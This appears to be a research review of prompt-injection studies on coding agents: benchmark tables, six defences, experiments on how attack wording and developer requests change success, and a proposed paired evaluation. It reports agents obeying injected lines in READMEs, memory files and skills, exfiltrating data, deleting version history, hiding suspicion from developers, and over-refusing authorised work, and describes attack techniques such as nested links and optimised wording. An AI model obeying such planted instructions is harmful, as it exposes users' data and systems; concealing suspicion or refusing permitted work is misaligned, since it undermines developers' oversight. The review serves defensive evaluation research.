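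Each model ran three times per task in the same harness, Terminus-2. The last column below is calculated from U and R, and is Youden's J if completing the task counts as following the cue. This is only approximate, because an agent can use the cue correctly and still fail the task.

| Model | U | R | T | U + R − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% | 72% | 0.71 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 72% | 52% | 37% | 0.24 |
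| MiniMax-M2.7 | 66% | 50% | 33% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 61% | 45% | 28% | 0.06 |
| GLM-5 | 66% | 38% | 25% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% | 23% | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57% | 34% | 20% | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 28% | 18% | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 63% | 24% | 15% | −0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% | 9% | −0.13 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed similar shares of the original tasks, 73% and 70%. GPT-5.5 was better at using cues, but it carried out 73% of the distractors it saw, while Opus carried out 6%. On tasks that each model could normally do, GPT-5.5 completed the task without carrying out the distractor in 16% of runs, compared with 72% for Opus. GPT-5.5 usually finished the user's task and then carried out the distractor too, so a test that measured only task completion would have missed the problem.

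A low T is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose an agent acts on every line with the same probability p, whatever the line is, and always completes the task when it uses the cue. Then U = p and R = 1 − p, so

T = p(1 − p),

which reaches 25% when p is ½. An agent that decided by tossing a coin would therefore outscore GPT-5.5. Youden's J would be 0 for this agent at any p, which makes it the better measure of whether an agent tells the lines apart. Opus is far ahead on either measure.

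### Relevance and company

The distractors in the main test closely match the task. Mavali and colleagues also wrote a version that fitted only the general workspace and another that fitted neither the workspace nor the task. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of the unrelated distractors, 68% of those that fitted the workspace and 50% of those that fitted the task. Qwen-3.6-35B also resisted fewer distractors as the fit became closer.

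However, the printed examples differ in tone as well as relevance. All three ask the agent to write a list of installed software packages to a file. The unrelated version cites a policy and insists on the list before any work starts, while the closely related one politely asks for the list to help restore recent edits. The change in tone could explain some of the drop in resistance.

A second experiment kept the distractor but removed the useful cue. Both models then carried out the distractor less often, by 9 to 19 points depending on the model and the version of the distractor. The cue apparently made the distractor more believable, which is a problem for instruction files, where good advice normally surrounds an attacker's line. Gadgil and colleagues saw something like the reverse in *Bad Memory*, where a blatant attack seemed to make models warier of a subtle one.

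The distractor's location mattered less, as long as the model could read the text. Across the ten models, agents carried out 66% of the distractors they saw in command output, 53% of those in code comments and 73% of those in data files. They carried out only 11% of those in images, videos and other binary files, probably because the models couldn't read the text reliably.

### Six defences

Defences against prompt injection ought to help here if they can separate the cue from the distractor. Mavali and colleagues tested six of them:

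- SIC rewrites everything the agent reads to remove instructions, and stops the run if any seem to remain.
- PromptArmor does the same rewriting, but only when a detector finds an instruction.
- Firewall removes text that looks like an injection unrelated to the user's request.
- Task Shield scores how much each instruction contributes to the request and tells the agent to ignore those that contribute nothing.
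- Spotlighting marks tool output as untrusted data.
- RUP repeats the user's request after each tool output, with a warning not to follow instructions in the output.

The first three columns of figures are for GPT-5.4 mini, which the researchers ran only once per task with each defence. The last two give T for the other models.

| Defence | U | R | T | T, MiniMax-M2.7 | T, Qwen-3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
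| None | 63.1% | 24.1% | 15.2% | 33.3% | 37.3% |
| SIC | 0.0% | 93.5% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 4.3% |
| PromptArmor | 55.9% | 47.9% | 26.8% | 34.8% | 27.0% |
| Firewall | 40.6% | 78.4% | 31.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Task Shield | 57.6% | 91.2% | 52.5% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 55.6% | 66.7% | 37.0% | 40.5% | 35.7% |
| RUP | 63.6% | 80.3% | 51.1% | 41.5% | 37.3% |

SIC shows most clearly that blocking attacks can also stop agents from completing their tasks. It cut the share of all runs in which GPT-5.4 mini carried out the distractor from 65% to 3%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 1%. Its rewriting model is told to remove any instruction and to favour security when in doubt, so it removed the cues along with the distractors.

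Mavali and colleagues conclude that current defences largely fail to improve task alignment, with Task Shield on GPT-5.4 mini as an exception. This seems too harsh on RUP, which raised T from 15% to 51% on GPT-5.4 mini without reducing the use of cues. It raised T by 8 points on MiniMax and made no difference on Qwen. Reminding a model what the user wanted appears to help some models and adds little overhead, though none of them matched the level Opus reached without a defence.

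Task Shield's good result may not hold for distractors that its scoring prompt doesn't cover. Its original developers published no code, so Mavali and colleagues reconstructed its prompts. Their scoring prompt instructs the model to give zero to unrequested logging, audits, registration and collection of system information, which fairly describes TAB's distractors.

With Task Shield, agents running on MiniMax and Qwen saw the distractor in only 6% to 7% of runs, compared with more than 80% normally, so their near-zero results don't look like a failure to tell the lines apart. Task Shield doesn't delete text, so the agents must have stopped or run into trouble before reaching the lines, perhaps because the extra model calls used up the time limit.

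### Irrelevant lines and unauthorised lines

TAB's distractors are harmless. Carrying one out leaves behind an unnecessary file or setting, and GPT-5.5 may have judged that this would not harm the user. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should follow instructions in project files that are clearly intended and low-risk, so some of this behaviour may be deliberate. The same model never exposed the SSH key in the tests by Gadgil and colleagues. GPT-5.5's 27% score for distraction resistance is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would refuse harmful instructions. Mavali and colleagues leave harmful distractors to future work.

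TAB's definition of a distractor is a more serious problem. It covers any instruction that is unrelated to the user's goal and unnecessary for the task, which includes many of the maintainers' standing rules in an AGENTS.md file. An agent that ignored everything the user hadn't requested could therefore do very well on TAB while disregarding those rules.

The cues are also easier to recognise than genuine guidance usually is. In the database task, the cue mostly describes the problem, while the distractor gives an order. An agent could do well by using facts and ignoring orders. This may be why RUP, which warns against following any instruction in tool output, did not reduce GPT-5.4 mini's use of cues. The two lines about tests and backups are both orders, so an agent that ignored orders would ignore both.

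Opus 4.5 came last on Skill-Inject because it would not carry out actions that a policy had authorised but the user hadn't requested. Opus 4.7 came first on TAB, where refusing unrequested actions is correct. Opus 4.7 may have better judgement, but the same reluctance to take unrequested actions would produce both results. Running Opus 4.7 on Skill-Inject's authorised lines would help show which explanation is right.

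Newer models could behave differently again. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, which ARC Prize's *Results* added to its reasoning-test scores in November 2026, weren't available when the two benchmarks appeared. Fujinuma and colleagues' rerun tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Nemotron-3-Super as well as Sonnet 4.5. Before any defence, attacks succeeded 52.5% of the time against DeepSeek and 12.2% against Nemotron. Without results for authorised lines, it's unclear whether Nemotron is better at recognising attacks or just follows fewer of the instructions it reads.

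## How does wording change what agents notice and what they do?

An attacker who adds a directive to an instruction file can phrase it as an order or a suggestion, make it sound calm or insistent, and present it as routine maintenance. The developer's own request to the agent can also be precise or careless. These differences in wording could affect both whether the agent carries out the injected directive and the alert rate, the share of test runs in which the agent flags the injected content as suspicious.

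Studies from 2026 show that wording can greatly affect whether an attack works. Against one model, a line with automatically optimised wording worked about 94% of the time, while a line that asked for the same thing using standard tricks worked about 10% of the time. It is much harder to say which property of the wording is responsible, because researchers who set out to vary one property usually changed others too. Agents also sometimes call a file an attack and still write the insecure code the attacker wanted, though the evidence that noticing an attack doesn't help agents resist it is weaker than it first looks.

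### Orders and suggestions

*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how the directness of an instruction affects agents. The researchers built ReadSecBench, a collection of 500 README files from GitHub projects in five programming languages. To the setup or requirements section of each file, they added an instruction that, if followed, would send private data to an outside server. The main tests used Anthropic's computer-use agent, which can operate a whole computer, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, already an old model when the paper appeared in March 2026. An attack counted as successful only if the private data reached the server.

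One version of the instruction ordered the agent to upload a file, one suggested backing the file up, one proposed syncing it with the team, and one cited a company policy. Orders worked best, succeeding about 84% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*. The team and policy versions worked moderately well. The agent refused suggestions more often and, according to its logs, also skipped some because they looked optional.

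This isn't a sign of suspicion, and neither was Qwen Code skipping the setup steps as irrelevant. The agent might skip the maintainers' suggestions too.

The four versions differ in tone and in the action they name (uploading, backing up or syncing). An agent could respond to the suggestion by making a local copy, which would count as a failed attack.

Whether the agent complied depended on the action requested. In a smaller test with seven runs per combination, all using direct orders, the agent uploaded a private file in six of seven runs and copied it to a remote server in six, but emailed it in only one. Kao and colleagues suggest that models have learned to be careful with email but not with file operations that carry the same risk. All three actions send the data off the computer, so the harm itself can't explain the difference.

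### Behind a link

Agents often follow links in project documentation, so an attacker can put a malicious instruction in a linked file. Help Net Security reports that attacks succeeded in about 91% of tests when the instruction was two links away from the README, but the paper's abstract gives 85% as the highest success rate.

In the detailed results, the agent uploaded the file in six of seven runs when the instruction was in the README and in all seven when it was one or two links away, so the gain may be small. Uploads then fell to five of seven at three links and three of seven at four or five. Kao and colleagues believe that one link makes the agent less cautious and that deeper nesting makes it more cautious. Uploads may also have fallen because the agent stopped following links before it reached the instruction.

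They recommend that agents follow at most one level of links. This would keep agents from reading the deeper files, but they would still read the README and the files it links to directly, where almost every upload succeeded.

Moving the instruction to a linked file had a larger effect on detection. Kao and colleagues gave several models a README and asked whether it was safe. GPT-4o and o3 each flagged 90% of the READMEs that contained the instruction and none of the clean ones. When the README only linked to the instruction, GPT-4o flagged 30% and o3 flagged 10%, probably because the README's own text was harmless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the agent, flagged 30% of the READMEs that contained the instruction and none that linked to it.

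The paper concludes that neither scanners nor models detect these attacks reliably. That is fair for linked files, but GPT-4o and o3 had a Youden's J of 0.9 for instructions in the README itself. That test was easy, though, because the clean READMEs weren't chosen to include genuine requests to upload private files, which a reviewer might have mistaken for attacks. Opus 4.5 did equally well as a reviewer on Skill-Inject until the researchers added a policy authorising the injected lines. It then rejected every skill.

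Human readers noticed less. Fifteen people at a European university each reviewed three of the altered READMEs, and none identified the instruction. But the researchers had asked them to improve the text's clarity, not to look for attacks.

### Recommending and insisting

In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) planted a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file that discouraged defensive checks, the code that tests whether an input is valid before using it. They compared a qualified version, which presented leaving out these checks as good engineering practice, with a forceful version, which demanded it. Both versions gave the reason that code inside a project should trust whatever other parts of the project pass to it. The instruction is dual-use because maintainers of performance-critical software could reasonably give similar advice.

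The researchers used 36 tasks from SecRepoBench, a benchmark in which agents fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The tasks covered 12 types of software weakness, and each type had its own pair of files. The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the open-source agent OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B and with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A completion counted as secure if it compiled and the program no longer crashed on an input known to crash the flawed version.

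Neither version had a consistent effect on the share of secure completions, which changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points compared with having no file. Four of the six changes were improvements, but the largest change was three tasks, and the researchers treat any change of fewer than six tasks as indistinguishable from chance.

Individual results varied more than these totals suggest. The researchers compared the same task with and without a file 204 times, and security differed in 30 of those comparisons. The code written with the file was less secure in 15 and more secure in the other 15, as one would expect from random variation between runs. Treating the comparisons as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to +5 points for the files' average effect. They aren't quite independent, because each result without a file appears in two comparisons. The average could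 also hide a larger effect on one type of weakness.

By contrast, Opus 4.7 usually installed the outdated library in *Bad Memory*, possibly because the library rule named a specific action, while the memory files stated a principle that the agent had to apply to each piece of code. An agent could accept the principle and still decide that a particular check was necessary.

Even a clear difference in results between the forceful and qualified files would have been hard to attribute to forceful wording, because the forceful files were also longer, at 601 to 702 words compared with 382 to 420. The extra text included pressure to write fast code, an example of what to avoid, an instruction to give no weight to comments suggesting a check, and a narrower definition of correct code. The researchers also had no harmless memory file for comparison, so they couldn't separate the effect of the bad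 advice from that of having any file at all.

### Noticing an attack and acting on it

DeepSeek called the file an attack in a third of its sessions with the forceful version and in none with the qualified version.

Recognizing the file as an attack did not reliably lead the agent to write secure code. Across the set-ups, the agent called the file an attack in its reasoning in 18 sessions. In three of these, it wrote insecure code for a task it had completed securely without the file, and in two the reverse happened. In one of the three, DeepSeek described the file as adversarial and decided to disregard it, but still wrote insecure code.

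DeepSeek may have made an ordinary coding mistake in that session rather than obeyed an attack it had recognized. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran each task only once under each condition. The files also had no measurable effect on security overall, so recognizing the attack could have prevented little harm. A stronger test of whether recognition helps would use an attack that usually works and compare sessions that flagged it with sessions that did not.

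The study has firmer evidence that agents can notice something suspicious without telling the developer. Only four of the 18 suspicious sessions named the file in the final message, the part a developer usually reads. Claude Code, by contrast, named the file in about two-thirds of its final messages but never called it an attack, although the researchers could see only a summary of its reasoning.

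In one session, Claude Code explained that it had left out extra checks because CLAUDE.md asked it to, and warned that malformed input could still cause a memory error. The code was insecure, but a reviewer would have known what was wrong and which file caused it. DeepSeek's suspicion, which appeared only in its reasoning, would have been less useful to that reviewer, but a study that counted such suspicion would give DeepSeek the higher alert rate.

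### Harm presented as routine

*Trojan's Whisper* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested guidance that describes a harmful action as normal practice and leaves the agent to carry it out later. In one example, the guidance described a project's version history as disposable clutter. When the user later asked the agent to free disk space, it deleted the history.

Their tests, published in March, used OpenClaw, an agent that can reach the user's files and settings outside a single project. Skills for OpenClaw can supply guidance that the agent reads at start-up. The researchers created 26 malicious skills, paired each with two vague user requests and ran every pair on six models, for 312 runs in total. Attack success rates ranged from 16.0% to 64.2% depending on the model, and DeepSeek V3.2 was the most vulnerable.

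These rates give equal weight to very different outcomes, such as a stolen credential and a sponsored message in a weather report. Ten of the skills tried to make the agent run harmful commands, eight tried to make it give unsafe advice, and eight inserted advertising or other unwanted content.

The experiment can't show how much the routine framing contributed. In a baseline test without injected guidance, DeepSeek-V3's rates of harmful action were zero in three attack categories and 12%, 22% and 50% in the other three. Comparing results with and without guidance in this one model suggests that the guidance as a whole had an effect. A test of the framing would also need guidance that asked plainly for the same actions.

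Other features of the guidance could have helped the attack succeed. The guidance claimed to reflect official practice, surrounded the harmful parts with accurate technical detail and encouraged the agent to act without asking. It also reached the model before the user's first request. Similarly, the file that worked in the Downloads-folder attack on Codex was long as well as mundane, so its length may have contributed.

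The malicious skills got past most scanners. LLM Guard, an open-source set of filters, flagged none of the 26, and two other methods flagged one each. This is partly because the researchers had revised the skills until a model acting as a security reviewer accepted them.

A commercial service rates skills from 0 (harmless) to 100 (highly malicious). It gave the ten most harmful skills an average of 19.75, and it gave 100 to an official OpenClaw skill that modifies the system. Liu, Tan and colleagues see the score of 100 as evidence that the service can detect overt threats. But if the official skill is genuine, that score is a false alarm, and the service rated the skill as far more dangerous than the attacks.

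### Optimised wording

Software can search for wording that works, so an attacker doesn't have to know why it works. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested lines that tell an agent to import the attacker's package instead of a standard one, such as the numerical library NumPy. Their system, PackHallu, optimises the wording automatically.

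The main tests, reported in October, used the open-source agent OpenHands with five models of 7 to 31 billion parameters. The table compares PackHallu's wording with three alternatives. The first two columns of figures are averages over all five models and five packages, and the last column covers one model. PackHallu's averages in the first two columns come from the paper, and all other averages are calculated from its detailed results.

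| Wording of the line | Agent imported the package | Code also ran and used it | Imported, Qwen3-Coder-30B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction repeated | 13.6% | 9.6% | 4.7% |
| Combination of standard tricks | 15.0% | 11.4% | 9.7% |
| Optimised by TAP, an earlier method | 44.9% | 33.8% | 34.8% |
| Optimised by PackHallu | 79.3% | 67.7% | 93.6% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that PackHallu did more than five times as well as the combination of standard tricks. It did about 1.8 times as well as TAP, which is a fairer comparison because TAP also optimises the wording.

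These comparisons kept the tasks, the agent and the attacker's goal the same, and every method except the repeated instruction added a similar amount of text. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that wording can greatly change the success rate. They don't show which features were responsible, because an optimised line can differ from a plain one in tone, emphasis and the reasons it gives. Repeating the instruction worked poorly, which suggests that making a line longer and more insistent isn't enough.

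The optimised wording also worked on packages, agents and models it wasn't optimised for. Wang and colleagues optimised it for NumPy, then changed only the package names for the other tests. The success rate was 70.0% for NumPy and 86.2% for pandas, a data analysis library. In the main tests, PackHallu's wording was optimised on the same agent and model that it attacked, but Wang and colleagues report that it also transferred well to others. Their evaluation covered eight agents and 13 models in total. Transfer makes the attack more practical, since someone who publishes a rule file doesn't know which agents will read it.

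They also tested prompt injection detectors on the altered rule files. The detectors either missed most of the attacks or raised many false alarms.

PackHallu's tests include no authorised replacements, such as a company's own modified version of a public package, so they don't show whether agents would treat a maintainer's instruction differently from the attacker's.

### The developer's own request

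In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks the same and varied the developer's request. Their benchmark, CIPR, combines four tasks, four ways of phrasing the request and three sets of skills and rules. They tested each combination in 20 real repositories with two versions of the attack, or 1,920 runs in total. The main results, from August, are for Codex with GPT-5.4.

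The attacks show how a developer's request affects which files the agent opens, runs and questions. They were scripts in configuration and test files that stole data when they ran, so they don't test whether an agent obeys a sentence in AGENTS.md.

| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert | Completed the task without a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 34.9% |
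| Install the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 44.7% |

The attack success rate was 5.3 times as high when the task was to run tests as when it was to fix a bug, although the paper gives the ratio as 4.5. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent installing a project treats a configuration file as something to inspect, while an agent running tests treats a test file as something to run. In one pair of runs in the same repository, the agent warned the user about a suspicious script during installation but ran the poisoned test file without comment.

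File type may also explain the difference between those two tasks, because the attack was in a configuration file for installation and in a test file for the other three tasks. Running tests and fixing a bug both had the attack in a test file. Much of the difference between them probably arises because an agent can fix a bug without running the poisoned test.

An agent also can't become suspicious of text it hasn't read. The researchers report how often the agent read the poisoned file in the runs without extra skills or rules. Based on those figures, the agent never read the file in about 12 of the 71 successful attacks during test-running.

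The phrasing of a request affected attack success much less than the task did. The researchers collected real requests to coding agents from social media and sorted them into 15 styles. They chose the three styles whose attack results differed most from those of a plain request in preliminary tests. Across the main tests, attacks succeeded in 25.8% of runs with the plain request, 26.5% with a vague request full of typos, 21.1% with a vague, chatty request and 20.5% with a terse, incomplete one.

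Only the terse style differed significantly from the plain request (p = 0.036), and that difference would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing three styles.

Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations of how a terse request affects the agent. In the main results, they say that an underspecified request makes the agent explore more thoroughly and discover the poisoned files. In the case study, they say that the agent does less. It made 37 tool calls and ran two test commands after a terse request, compared with 52 tool calls and six test commands after a plain one.

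The second explanation fits the overall figures better. With terse requests, the agent raised alerts in 10.6% of runs, down from 12.7%, and completed 54.7% of tasks, down from 62.3%. The share of runs in which it completed the task without a successful attack also fell slightly, from 42.5% to 40.5%, so developers would gain little by writing shorter requests.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest that typos make agents less likely to raise an alert, but the effect may well be due to chance. In runs without extra skills or rules, the alert rate fell from 11.8% to 8.1%. Across all the main runs, it fell only from 12.7% to 11.9%, and with GPT-5.5 it rose from 10.0% to 15.0%.

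The agent software mattered more than the phrasing. Without extra skills or rules, attacks succeeded in 22.6% of runs when GPT-5.4 ran in Codex and in 7.7% when it ran in OpenCode.

### Alerts that come too late

CIPR also bears on whether noticing an attack prevents it. One of its three configurations gave the agent ordinary skills, and another added security rules, such as not running unverified code. With the rules, the alert rate rose from 10.1% to 14.8% and the attack success rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, though the fall in attack success is small enough to be due to chance.

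Zhu and colleagues conclude that the rules mainly improve detection rather than prevention, often because the alert comes too late to stop the attack. An agent may indeed run a script and only then comment on what it did, but the totals don't show how often this happens. Even if every additional alert had stopped an attack, the success rate would have fallen by only 4.7 points. That is hard to distinguish from the observed fall of 3.2 points, because each rate has a margin of error of about 3 points.

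A simple formula separates the two things that a warning has to do. If n is the probability that an agent notices an attack, a the probability that the attack still succeeds after it notices, and b the probability that it succeeds otherwise, then

attack success rate = n × a + (1 − n) × b.

More noticing lowers the overall success rate only if attacks succeed less often when the agent notices them than when it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent notices 20% of attacks and that half of the unnoticed ones succeed. The overall success rate is 40% if noticing always stops the attack and 50% if noticing makes no difference. The alert rate is the same in both cases, so to distinguish them a study would have to report success separately for runs with and without an alert, and record whether the alert came before the harmful action. Neither CIPR's totals nor the 18 suspicious sessions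 in the Bochum study are enough to estimate those two success rates reliably.

### Which effects come from wording

The comparisons differ in how much besides wording they changed.

| Comparison | What else changed | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Order or suggestion (Kao and colleagues) | The verb, and possibly the action | Orders worked better, but tone may not be the only reason |
| README or linked file (Kao and colleagues) | The position of the line | Detection fell sharply; any gain in attack success was small |
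| Qualified or forceful (Santos de Moura and colleagues) | Length and content | No consistent effect on security; one model became more suspicious |
| Routine framing or no guidance (Liu, Tan and colleagues) | Whether any guidance was present | The guidance had an effect, but its framing was not isolated |
| Standard or optimised line (Wang and colleagues) | Possibly the reasons given | Wording as a whole had a large effect |
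| Plain or terse request (Zhu and colleagues) | The amount of information | A small effect, probably because the agent did less |
| Running tests or fixing a bug (Zhu and colleagues) | How often the agent ran the file | A large effect of the task, not of its phrasing |

TAB's comparison of relevant and irrelevant distractors has a similar weakness, because the tone of the printed examples changes along with their relevance.

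When the attacker's request stayed the same, only the optimised wording had a large effect. That gives attackers an advantage over maintainers, who usually write a rule once without testing thousands of alternatives. Suppose an agent follows 80% of plainly worded genuine lines and 94% of optimised malicious ones. Its Youden's J would be −0.14, meaning it would be more likely to follow an attacker's line than a maintainer's. The 80% is invented, because none of these studies measured how often the same agents followed comparable genuine instructions.

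## What evaluation would settle the question?

Skill-Inject came close to the right test by changing only the policy, but it didn't vary tone or authorship. The studies of wording varied the attack but didn't include comparable genuine instructions. Researchers could combine the two approaches in one experiment with existing methods.

### Building the matched files

The experiment would start from real repositories and the instruction files their maintainers wrote. The files should be real because the text around an added line can affect how believable that line looks, as it did in TAB.

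For each repository, the researchers would choose an ordinary task, such as fixing a bug, and write a dual-use line that applies during it. For example, the line might tell the agent to run the project's backup script after changing any files. The researchers would then prepare six versions of the project.

| Version | What the researchers change | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| No added line | Nothing | Fix the bug |
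| Harmless line | Add a rule of similar length about naming log files | Fix the bug and follow the rule |
| Genuine line | Add the backup line, with a maintainer's approval | Fix the bug and run the script |
| Unapproved author | Attribute the backup line to an outsider whom nobody approved | Fix the bug, and ask before running the script |
| Forbidding policy | Forbid uploads to the backup server in the system prompt | Fix the bug without running the script |
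| Harmful consequence | Make the script send the files to an outsider's server | Fix the bug without running the script |

The last four versions have the same sentence in the same place. Each of the last three differs from the genuine version in one respect, so the researchers can tell which difference the agent responded to. The agent must also be able to observe that difference. If it can't find out who added the sentence, for example, its Youden's J for the genuine and unapproved versions has to be 0.

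The first two versions are controls. The version with no added line measures how often, if ever, an agent runs the backup script on its own initiative. The version with the harmless line tests whether adding any sentence at all changes the agent's work, a control that the memory-file study by Santos de Moura and colleagues lacked.

Sometimes the attacker's line has to differ from the genuine one, for instance because it names another server. One person can then write both lines without knowing which server is the attacker's, keeping the tone, length and position the same. The researchers could then train a simple classifier on the lines alone. If it can sort them by style, the lines are not well matched, and the agent may be able to sort them the same way.

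To study tone, the researchers would write each line in a calm and a forceful form and use both in the genuine and malicious versions. If forceful wording raised the benign compliance rate and the attack success rate by 20 points each, the agent would be more obedient but no worse at telling the lines apart. If it raised only the attack success rate, J would fall by 20 points.

People who didn't write the lines should also confirm the right answer for each version. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports an audit in which three experts checked attack targets that had already passed the benchmark's own validation. By majority vote, they judged only 86.7% of the supposedly harmful targets in language tasks to be valid. If an eighth of the lines labelled malicious in a test were acceptable, an agent with perfect judgement would follow them and have an attack success rate of about 12%.

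### An existing set of pairs

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, have already paired malicious requests with legitimate ones for coding agents. Their October paper contains ten pairs, and they ran each request 15 times per model under each of two defences. In one pair, the malicious request is to add an attacker's login key to a server, and the legitimate one is to add the key that the project's deployment system uses. In another, the requests are to install an untrusted package and to install one that the project needs.

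Both requests in a pair reached the agent through the same failing test, not through an instruction file. The two defences were a general warning that tool output might be unsafe and a detailed security policy that restricted specific kinds of action. J in the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Model and defence | Benign compliance | Attack success | J, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
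| Claude Sonnet 4.5, general warning | 100% | 94.7% | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed policy | 60.7% | 6.0% | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general warning | 88.7% | 66.0% | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, detailed policy | 20.7% | 11.3% | 9.4 |

Measured by both attack success and benign compliance, the detailed policy made Sonnet much better at telling benign requests from malicious ones, but made GPT-5.4-mini worse. Judged by attack success alone, the policy appears to have helped both models.

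The results for individual pairs are less consistent. Under the detailed policy, GPT-5.4-mini changed file permissions in 60.0% of runs when the request was malicious and in 13.3% when it was legitimate. Neither model ever added a login key, regardless of whose key it was.

Fu and colleagues describe the lost compliance as over-refusal, but the policy restricted many of the legitimate actions. It covered changes to permissions and to the file of authorised login keys, whatever reason the request gave. An agent that refused to add the deployment key was following the policy, so its refusal doesn't show poor judgement. A better test would state which keys and servers the project had approved, so that the policy permitted one request in each pair and forbade the other.

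The pairs also vary in how closely they match. In one pair, the malicious request is to read an API key, a password for a software service, and send it away. The legitimate request is to add a harmless entry to a to-do list, which involves no key. An agent could score well on this pair just by refusing anything that involves a key. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not aim to make every pair equivalent.

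### Scoring what the agent did

In the backup example, the test environment can replace each server with a harmless stand-in that records every file it receives. The result then depends on which files reach each stand-in, not on whether the agent promised to run the script, refused politely or described the line as suspicious. The researchers can record those responses separately as alerts.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) shows how to do most of this with ordinary code. Its checks examine the agent's tool calls, their arguments and the emails it sent. They score the user's task and the attack separately, because an agent can complete both. A coding benchmark would also need to run the code that the agent wrote. In *Bad Memory*, for example, the malicious rule was an instruction to write code that would later expose an SSH key, so a check that ended with the agent's session could have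 missed the harm.

How an agent reaches a correct result can matter too. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5's success rate on a set of retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% when the scoring also considered whether the agent had followed the proper procedure. A coding agent might likewise fix the bug, upload the files and delete the evidence, leaving a repository that looks fine.

The evaluation needs a separate score for how often an agent asks the user, since an agent could reach a J of 1 by asking about every line. If an agent asks about the backup line, a scripted user can answer truthfully and the run can continue. The researchers would then report that score alongside what the agent finally did.

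### When another model has to judge

Code can't settle questions about meaning, such as whether a comment in the finished program warns the next developer clearly enough. Researchers usually give such questions to a judge model, whose mistakes can distort the results.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the size of the distortion. Let θ be the true attack success rate, q₁ the probability that the judge recognises a successful attack, and q₀ the probability that it recognises a failed one. The expected rate that the judge reports is

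p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time in both cases. If the true rate is 1%, the judge will report 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05, or 5.9%. Most of the reported attacks never happened. Rearranging the formula gives a corrected rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Here that is (0.059 − 0.05)/0.9, which gives the true rate of 1%. Researchers have to estimate q₀ and q₁ from human-labelled runs, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate.

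The same error shrinks the measured J if the judge is equally accurate on runs with genuine lines and runs with malicious ones. The constant 1 − q₀ then cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, and the measured J is the true J multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1. In this example, a true J of 0.80 would be measured as 0.72. If the judge's accuracy differs between the two kinds of run, the measured J could be too high or too low. For a similar reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's accuracy on one model's output carries over to another's.

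An automated judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it judges. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) used one only for phone-agent runs that a check of the final state couldn't settle, and a human expert agreed with it in 70 of 76 cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had read the injected text, which a coding harness could log. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four judges did only slightly better than chance against 6,642 human labels. That audit covered older models' chatbot answers, and only those that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, so it selected hard cases. It is a good reason to measure a judge's accuracy on the attacks in the actual test, but it doesn't show how accurate a judge of coding agents would be.

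### How many pairs are enough?

Each repository gives a matched pair of results, one for the genuine line and one for a malicious version. Suppose 100 repositories give the following results.

| | Followed the malicious line | Refused the malicious line |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the genuine line | 40 | 45 |
| Refused the genuine line | 5 | 10 |

The benign compliance rate is 85% and the attack success rate is 45%, so J is 0.40. J depends only on the 50 pairs in which the agent followed one line and refused the other. It followed only the genuine line in 45 of these and only the malicious line in five, which gives (45 − 5)/100 = 0.40. The 40 pairs in which it followed both lines raise both rates equally, and the ten in which it refused both raise neither.

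A sign test uses these 50 pairs to check whether chance could explain the result. If the agent couldn't tell the lines apart, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With six such pairs, the probability that all six would go the same way is

2 × (½)⁶ = 0.031,

where the 2 allows for either direction. With five, it is 0.063, which misses the usual 5% threshold. An experiment therefore needs at least six changed outcomes, all in one direction, before this test can find anything. A net change of six isn't enough, because eight changes one way and two the other give a p-value of 0.11. None of the changes in the memory-file study was large enough to pass.

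The same method can compare two wordings of an attack. If s is the true shift in the success rate and d is the share of pairs in which the outcome differs, the approximate number of pairs needed is

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − s²))² / s².

The constant 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists.

| Shift to detect | Pairs with a different outcome | Pairs needed |
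|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15% | About 115 |
| 10 points | 30% | About 233 |
| 5 points | 15% | About 469 |

In the first row, the researchers would expect about 17 changed pairs, 14 in one direction and three in the other. Without pairing, they would need about 199 tasks in each group to detect a fall from 20% to 10%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons because they remove the noise from tasks that are easy or hard under both conditions.

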